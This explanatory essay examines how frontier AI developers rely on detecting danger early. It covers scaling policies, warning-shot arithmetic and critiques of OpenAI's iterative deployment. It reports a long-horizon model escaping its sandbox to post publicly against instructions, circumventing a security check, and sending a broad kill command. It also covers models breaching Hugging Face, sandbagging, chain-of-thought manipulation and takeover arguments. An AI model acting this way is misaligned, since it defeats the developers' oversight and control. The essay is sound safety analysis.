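# How frontier AI developers rely on detecting danger before it becomes catastrophic

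## What it means to rely on detecting danger in time

Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day, work in a cycle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all roughly follow it. They build and test a model, release it, watch how people use it and how it behaves, correct the faults they find, and then build a stronger one. None of them can prove beforehand that a new model is harmless, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* openly admits that theory alone will not predict every problem. The cycle therefore rests on the assumption that people will find a serious danger while they can still do something about it.

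### Two forms of the practice

Under iterative deployment, a developer releases successive models and uses what it learns from real use to make the next one safer. Under a capability trigger, the developer decides in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, tests new models for it, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. OpenAI uses both approaches together, and applied both to Astra, a model it released in September 2026.

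OpenAI had launched the first model it rated as High in cybersecurity ability that February. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its protections against criminal hacking with every later launch. In its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to drop its restrictions), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits new training methods for the gain. Its own automated attacks had exposed some of the earlier weak points, so the company was not learning from public releases alone.

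The trigger worked on the same model before any customer had used it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that on August 7, internal test results and expert assessments led it to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Without waiting for Astra to harm anyone, the company then required monitoring for all use of the model with tools, including use inside the company.

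Learning from release works only if today's model fails in ways that are mild enough to recover from and similar to how the next model will fail. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. A trigger has to work before there is any failure to learn from, so it depends heavily on the quality of the test.

### The main terms

A scaling policy is a developer's published framework that ties capability levels to required safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a policy, more than double the number at the start of that year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares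 twelve policies, including those of Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The shared elements it lists include conditions for halting development and schedules for testing during training, before release and afterwards.

Many of these policies centre on the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Anthropic's first policy was of this kind. The research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

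The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of ability described in a policy that requires more safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, so "critical" means different things at the two companies.

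To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help cause severe harm or cause it on its own. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes some of the most expensive, trials in which people without expertise attempt laboratory tasks on a harmless substitute for a dangerous germ. Much cheaper tests consist of questions about biology or chemistry. Because answering these questions is easier than causing severe harm, a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

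The "then" part consists of safeguards, the measures that keep a capability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous content, and restrict the strongest abilities to approved users. They also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who obtains them can undo the refusal training.

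A warning shot is a failure that reveals a serious danger while causing limited harm. Much of the optimism about detecting danger in time depends on warning shots coming before a catastrophe and on people heeding them. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it said it had hoped the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but that governments had acted slowly.

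### A short chronology

- 2019: OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, then released it in stages.
- September 19, 2023: Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed on December 18 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write policies of this kind.
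- May 2025: Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, a package aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, for the models that it judged to need them.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.
- July 2026: During internal tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
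- August and September 2026: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and released it on September 3 with a *Safety overview* (2026).
- November 18, 2026: In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to release. Its monitoring by then covered most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

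### What detection has to cover

Misuse by people is the most familiar danger. Someone asks a model for help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon, and the model gives it. A developer can test for this before release by posing as an attacker. After release, it can look for signs of misuse in what users ask and do, if they use the model on the developer's own service.

A model can also do damage with no malicious person involved. It may take a harmful shortcut to finish a task, deceive the person it works for, or enter a system nobody told it to enter. Researchers call this misalignment. In its account of Astra, OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate pathways to harm. The distinction matters because a filter that blocks malicious users does not stop a model that oversteps while working for an honest customer. To address misalignment, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions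 and stops activity that looks unauthorized.

Danger can also arise inside the company before a model is released, whether from the model under test, a thief trying to steal the weights or a malicious employee. Iterative deployment helps little at this stage because the model has no outside users yet. Scaling policies used to focus on release, and OpenAI's framework still ties its High threshold to release. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, and that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every internal use with tools.

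Anthropic describes a worse version of the internal danger, in which AI systems that a developer relies on heavily have opportunities to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. If people failed to detect such manipulation, the next instance would be harder to detect.

Some harms fall largely outside this scheme. OpenAI lists societal disruption, such as rising inequality and social tension, alongside misuse and misalignment as things that can go wrong. Testing a single model will reveal little of this disruption. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

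### The three conditions: visible, attributable, early

Developers can rely on detecting danger in time only if they can see a failure, trace it to its cause, and do both while there is still time to act. Doctors who prescribe a new drug depend on the same three conditions.

Suppose the drug slowly raises a patient's blood pressure. The patient feels nothing, and a doctor who doesn't measure it won't notice. The Hugging Face incident was similar in that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Measurement can also miss dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could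 go unnoticed before release.

When a model misbehaves, developers have to work out why, because the fault may lie in its training, a user's instructions, a missing safeguard or the test setup, and each calls for a different repair. Similarly, if a patient taking five medicines becomes dizzy and the doctor stops the wrong one, the cause remains and the patient loses a useful treatment. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, also depends on identifying a cause. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but the doubling counts only if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The company could therefore measure the acceleration accurately and still argue about whether it had crossed the threshold.

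Last, suppose that the drug damages the kidneys and the first symptom appears only after they have failed. The doctor sees the failure and knows its cause, but that doesn't help the patient. A sign is early enough only if there is still time to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

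Other evidence takes far longer to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk but found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### The main positions

In OpenAI's continuity view, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so releasing each one helps make the next one safe. Anthropic says its thresholds led it to build better safeguards, but that no company can meet the most demanding requirements alone. Google DeepMind relies on early warning tests and chooses its response by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Karnofsky sees voluntary if-then commitments as prototypes for regulation and thinks they are unlikely to keep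 risks low by themselves.

Critics mostly doubt that the promises bind anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes the complaint that their frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, welcomes the clearer structure but judges the framework "totally inadequate", especially against misalignment.

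OpenAI has since moved some way towards a stricter standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind required in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration for now.

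## The conditions under which detecting and correcting works

Even a visible, attributable and early sign of danger prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it adequately. A sign is early enough if the lead time is longer than the response time. The lead time is the time left before the harm becomes irreversible, and the response time is the time a developer needs to notice the sign, understand it and put an adequate safeguard in place.

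Let v be the probability that a warning sign appears and somebody sees it, a the probability that they trace it to the right cause, e the probability that it comes early enough, and r the probability of an adequate response, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability that one warning sign averts the catastrophe is then v × a × e × r.

### What one warning is worth

If v and a are each 0.9 and e and r are each 0.8, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.52. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. With these values, the warning fails almost half the time even though each step is likely to succeed. Because the factors multiply, one weak step also limits how much improving the others can help. If r were 0.4, the product would drop to 0.26, and perfect detection and diagnosis would raise it only to 0.32.

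Time spent on one step also leaves less for the others. A more careful diagnosis raises a but lengthens the response time, which lowers e. Developers can gain lead time by testing more often, or by leaving a safety buffer between the test result that triggers a response and the capability they consider dangerous. Governments usually need longer to respond than companies do. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, the newsletter Transformer warned that if lawmakers waited until a model had reached a dangerous capability, legislation might take another 24 months.

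A disaster that everyone notices can still be hard to attribute to AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay whose writers want to halt frontier AI development, considers a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. Scientists have never settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and a germ designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's involvement. Cyberattacks may be easier to attribute. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes was a clear sign of AI assistance.

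People can also agree on what happened and disagree about whether it was a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern on the public reaction to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic 2023 Bing chatbot. Gwern argued that calling something a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, so what alarms one person strikes another as an "easily patched minor bug".

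The value of r depends on that judgement. The *Warning Shots* essay treats AI progress itself as the danger, so it counts a rush to build AI defences after a cyberattack as a poor outcome. Someone who thinks the danger is insecure software would call the same rush an adequate response.

### Several warnings and the shared blind spot

A danger may give more than one warning. Suppose three come before the catastrophe, each has the 0.52 chance of success worked out above, and one adequate response is enough. The probability that all three fail is about 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48, or 0.11, so the chance of averting the catastrophe rises to about 0.89. This holds only if the warnings are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make another more likely to fail.

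Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a single cause hides all three warning signs. Otherwise the signs work as before, so the overall chance of detection is 0.7 × 0.89, or about 0.62. Adding more signs cannot raise it above 0.7. Six signs would give 0.69, whereas keeping three and halving the chance of a shared failure would give 0.76. A developer in this position gains more from finding out whether its tests share a weakness than from adding more tests of the same kind.

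Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a similar example for alignment techniques, the methods for making AI systems behave as intended. If ten techniques each failed one time in ten and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add nothing. After comparing seven real techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared, though with notable variation. The same arithmetic applies to warnings, although the paper studied safeguards.

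A model that recognises tests could create a blind spot of this kind by hiding the same ability in all of them. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that researchers have observed models underperforming in evaluations, which is called sandbagging, though so far only in experiments. A company's records may also share a blind spot with its filters. If the company keeps only the conversations that its filters flag as dangerous, it will have no record of the misuse they miss.

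Human experts can also be a shared cause of error. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Anyone who compared a measurement with that limit repeated the mistake, however many measurements they took.

Warnings can also fail together because people get used to them. If cyberattacks worsen gradually, each one may seem only slightly worse than the last. But dependence between warnings sometimes helps, because a company that has had one scare may watch more closely afterwards, which raises v for the next sign.

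### Why trial and error served aviation and medicine

Aviation became safe largely because people learned from accidents. The loss from each crash is limited, investigators can usually find the cause, and there are so many flights that each lesson protects a great many later passengers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the book's online supplement *Will there be warning shots?*, they credit the exhaustive investigation of every crash in the United States with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

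The other example is the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

Medical researchers limit losses by testing a new drug on a few people before doctors give it to many. They can also find causes without knowing every part of the body the way engineers know every part of a machine. They compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, and can often attribute a side effect to the drug long before anyone understands how the drug produces it.

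AI has some of these features. Developers get an enormous number of trials from ordinary use, and they can run a model through the same situation thousands of times, which no crash investigator can do with an aircraft. Most losses so far have been limited. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

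The causes of a failure are harder to find. A large model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Yudkowsky and Soares complained in August 2025 that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. Their criticism is strongest if correcting a problem requires the kind of explanation NASA had. The example of medicine suggests that a good comparison can sometimes replace an explanation, and developers could compare models trained with and without whatever they suspect caused the problem. But training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can't often compare full-size models this way.

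The trials are also less independent than they look. When products in medicine, finance and education all use the same model, a single fault can appear in all of them at once. A model's long safe record is also weaker evidence about its successor than the same number of flights would be about a single aircraft design, because a new model is in some respects a new design.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

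A 0.89 chance of averting a harm may be acceptable if people can repair the damage when prevention fails and try again, but it is much less acceptable if the harm is human extinction. The odds also worsen as the number of separate dangers grows. If there are five, each with an independent 0.89 chance of being averted, the chance of averting them all is about 0.56.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence allows no second attempt. Their supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides the future at the point where an AI, or a group of them, becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Until then, researchers can test a system, watch it fail and correct it. After that point the alignment has to hold, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it, so e in the chain is zero for that failure.

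On this view, gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, because the tests take place while people can still overpower the AI, and the real case does not. Suppose you are thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town. The townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour there tells you little about how he would act with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real opportunity to seize power, but any AI they fooled would be weaker than the one they were worried about. To apply the result to the stronger AI, they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could test that theory under the conditions that matter.

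An alignment researcher answers this in the discussion collected in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* by arguing that in reality there would be many generations of Bob. Each would do work with real consequences, and might go from intern to manager, then to mayor of a town and governor of a province. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely and expects larger and larger visible failures, so that if people did lose control, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

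Others in the discussion reply that a capable AI with hostile aims would see that an early attempt was foolish and would wait. Developers might catch and fix every scheme they could observe and still miss the one that mattered, since only an AI able to take over can fully test their monitoring. Another participant points out that things don't necessarily break when conditions change, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

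The dispute is therefore about whether a dangerous tendency would become visible before a system could act on it successfully, and whether lessons from weaker systems would carry over. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven partly because it doesn't settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The opposing forecast of many visible failures is also unproven, and it mainly concerns v and e. The researcher who makes it concedes that people might explain the failures away, which would be a failure of a or r.

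### The case for waiting until the danger is clearer

Safeguards designed before anyone has seen the danger may not work better, because they might aim at the wrong thing. Some rules, for example, apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power while they answer, which a training limit does not measure. Lawmakers might have chosen a better measure if they had waited.

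Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. In one study, models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a safeguard based on those scores alone would have missed the problem.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The newsletter Transformer saw merit in both concerns. It warned that conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk could be the catastrophe itself, but thought it premature to write particular capability thresholds into law, because too little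 was known about which capabilities to look for and how to test for them. It favoured making companies set their own conditions and keep to them. Deciding in advance can also protect the eventual decision from panic and motivated reasoning, according to *Preparing for a warning shot*.

"Waiting" can mean that a government holds off on regulating while companies go on building, or that the companies hold off on building. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, argues that the companies should wait. It says that uncertainty doesn't oblige anyone to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and that a company that wants to run it has to show that it is safe. This argument is persuasive to the extent that the experiment could be fatal. It is weaker against releasing a model whose worst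 likely failures are recoverable, where the knowledge gained may be worth the risk.

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). One reason, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that the effects become evident only once people have put the technology into products and used it widely. By then other things depend on it. In the chain, v and a tend to improve with time, while e and r get worse.

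Collingridge thought some control was possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and inexpensive to correct. He also named conditions that make correction harder, including competition, experts' dogmatic attachment to a favoured technology, and large investments in specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the competition and the investment. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on is expensive, even though updating a hosted model may be cheap.

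He also held that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that rule, since they regard building superintelligence as such a decision. Those who expect many visible failures along the way see it as a long series of smaller decisions, each of which people can still correct.

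## Learning from release: OpenAI's iterative deployment and its view of AGI as gradual

OpenAI built its case for iterative deployment over six years, beginning with GPT-2, a model it was reluctant to release. GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs of prose, but longer passages often turned into gibberish. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version and the source code for fear of misuse, and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that many academic researchers called the fears overblown or disingenuous, and that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI eventually released a partial version, then the full model months later.

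This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access to one model step by step and checks for problems at each step. Iterative deployment extends the idea to a series of models. A developer can stop a staged release that goes badly before most people have the model, but the lesson from a bad full public release comes too late for that model's first users and mainly benefits users of the next one.

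### How the practice became a doctrine

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI made the practice a general policy. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult. It preferred to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each, partly to minimise situations in which people have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were still relatively low.

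OpenAI wanted a gradual transition but did not promise one. It expected that even a slow start would probably be followed by rapid final stages, because AI might by then be speeding up its own progress. It also thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The company said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

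Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is how OpenAI explained its handling of GPT-2. It had since come to see AI development as gradual, and concluded that releasing models helps safety.

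### The argument in steps

OpenAI doesn't set the argument out formally. The company states the first two premises of the reconstruction below, and the other three are assumptions that the conclusion needs.

1. AI develops through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and the first AGI is one of them.
2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot predict every problem, but real use reveals many that they miss. *(Failures must be visible.)*
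3. The problems of one system resemble those of the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
4. Serious problems first appear in a form that does little harm. *(Failures must come early.)*
5. The developer can find the cause of a problem and improve its safeguards before a much stronger system arrives. *(Failures must be attributable, and the lead time must be longer than the response time.)*

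Conclusion: releasing each system and learning from it makes the next one safer.

The first premise, the continuity view, gives some support to the third, since systems that differ only a little are likely to have similar faults. It supports the fourth much less, because a small improvement in a model's ability can greatly increase what it gets done. Suppose a harmful task has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each step 95% of the time will finish the task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Someone who watched only for completed attacks would see almost none and then a great many, even though the model's success rate on single steps had risen steadily.

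In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection. He accepts iterative deployment for present models but expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. Several of OpenAI's releases looked like phase changes to him, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first reasoning model. He worries most about a future change that both makes safety methods fail and makes their failure more dangerous, which would make the third and fourth premises false together.

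Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones. This implies that a developer partly controls continuity. The third premise is more likely to hold if a company releases a model after every modest improvement than if it saves up a year of improvements for a single launch, even if research advances at the same rate in both cases.

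### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was closely involved in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He praised most of the 2025 text but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. He said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also denied that any of the caution came from thinking of AGI as a sudden event.

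OpenAI's account supports him on that last point. The company says it held GPT-2 back because of "concerns about malicious applications", which a person can have while expecting perfectly smooth progress. OpenAI also seems to have revised the passage. The version Zvi quotes, apparently an earlier one, says the company "didn't release" the model and calls its caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of such systems. The later version says it "initially" didn't release the model and calls the caution "outsized". This describes the staged release more accurately but keeps the disputed explanation.

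Brundage was more concerned about what the story implied for future decisions. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which worries count as alarmist and people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act on them. He considered this attitude, "Otherwise, just keep shipping", very dangerous for advanced AI. Waiting for that much evidence would use up most of the lead time.

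OpenAI doesn't state that standard, and even says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. Brundage therefore objects to the lesson a reader would draw from the example, and he has a good case. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, any more than a year without a fire shows that a household wasted its insurance premium. Zvi adds that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which nobody could have undone. Releasing it in stages let the company test whether it was harmless while it could still stop.

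### Continuous progress can be fast

The response published by MIRI, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's official position, focuses on the word "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous if new results follow the past trend, even if that trend is steep. OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the resulting world will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The author finds this hard to reconcile with the company's optimism about trial and error, since an upheaval that everyone predicted could still be unmanageable.

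The fifth premise is at risk here. Suppose a developer's response time is six months. If some measure of capability doubles every two years, models will be about 19% stronger by the time the safeguard is ready. If it doubles every three months, they will be four times as strong. Both curves are equally smooth, so a developer can't tell from the continuity view which one it is on.

At any given speed, many small steps teach more than one large step, which is a good reason to prefer frequent releases to rare ones. But a company that releases models faster than it can investigate their faults will release the next before it understands the last. OpenAI seemed to accept that speed matters for safety in 2023, when it wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", but the 2025 text contains no call to slow down.

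MIRI's response also questions how long developers can keep learning safely from each release. OpenAI hopes that more intelligent models will help to align still more intelligent ones, but admits that this is unproven. The response points out that nobody knows how capable a model must be to solve alignment, how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe, or which level is higher. If models could cause a catastrophe before they could solve alignment, iterative deployment would become unsafe before it produced a solution. OpenAI had already said in 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they relied on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

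### OpenAI's own reservations

OpenAI makes some of the critics' points itself in the 2025 text. It says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will naturally keep producing well-behaved models. It also foresees models whose risks are unacceptable despite their benefits. It might test such models only in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or keep the AI to itself and release only the tools or technologies the AI had developed.

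All these measures reduce the public's exposure to a model. The developer still learns from the model's use, but only among a small group it can watch. Zvi distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment for this reason. He thinks a developer can responsibly take bolder steps in closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the company has fully dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His complaint applies fully to open releases, but much less to a trial among a company's own staff.

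Closed trials have a drawback too, because they give developers fewer chances to see a failure, which weakens the second premise. A few hundred employees will not use a model in as many ways as hundreds of millions of customers do, and few of them will try to commit fraud with it. Restricting access still supports the fourth premise, since it makes the first failure more likely to be harmless.

Zvi says iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI says in the 2025 text that it may one day face unacceptable risks, but it doesn't say what it would have to observe to conclude that it did. It relies on its Preparedness Framework for such decisions.

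### The long-horizon model of 2026

The best example of the doctrine is an episode OpenAI disclosed on July 20, 2026. About two months earlier, the company had announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and let some staff use it under monitoring.

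OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. None of the company's deployment tests had captured this behaviour. Those tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and a model's persistence becomes a problem only when it works for a long time.

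In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report the result only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on the public site GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its work. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it, telling the user that it was doing so.

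OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can halt a session and alert the user. The old controls had checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to something nobody would have approved.

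The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. These included an attempt to access other employees' computing resources without good reason, and a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but timed out first. OpenAI restored limited access, and when it published its account, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

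Most of the five premises held. Real use revealed a problem that tests had missed, the harm was small, and OpenAI repaired much of the fault before giving more people access. The company concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence for the closed form of the practice, since OpenAI learned all this without a public release. We can infer little from it about what would have happened if millions of customers had been the first to use the model.

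The outcome also depended on what the model happened to post. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no damage because the submission described a better way to train a small language model. If the model had posted instructions for a weapon, OpenAI could not have undone the release even within the first hour.

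It also mattered that the model was open about what it was doing. Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, observes that models have mostly escaped their sandboxes to report that they had finished a task, which is how people find out. If they also escape for other reasons, developers may not hear of it. He praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but thinks it treated the symptoms rather than the cause. In his view, the model remembered its instructions but put finishing the task ahead of them, and the new monitor catches such attempts without removing the motive. He writes that iteration can work if it is used to find the underlying problem, but that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest fault.

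OpenAI partly answers this by reporting that when the model improved on the tests drawn from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use, so the repair did more than improve surveillance. But the replay covered only situations where OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved. It showed that the company could catch a known fault again, but it was a much weaker test of whether the company would notice a new kind of fault. The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month, and the models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

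### Towards evidence before training

By the autumn, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling the second premise increasingly shaky. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on September 6, Pachocki (2026) describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment by observation arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves.

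For such checks, OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The company rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. In the long-horizon episode, the chain of thought helped show that the model was deliberately evading a control. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

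Pachocki also expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. This is compatible with a continuous trend, but it makes the third and fifth premises harder to defend. He concludes that developers should scale up only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He sees one strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly: people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

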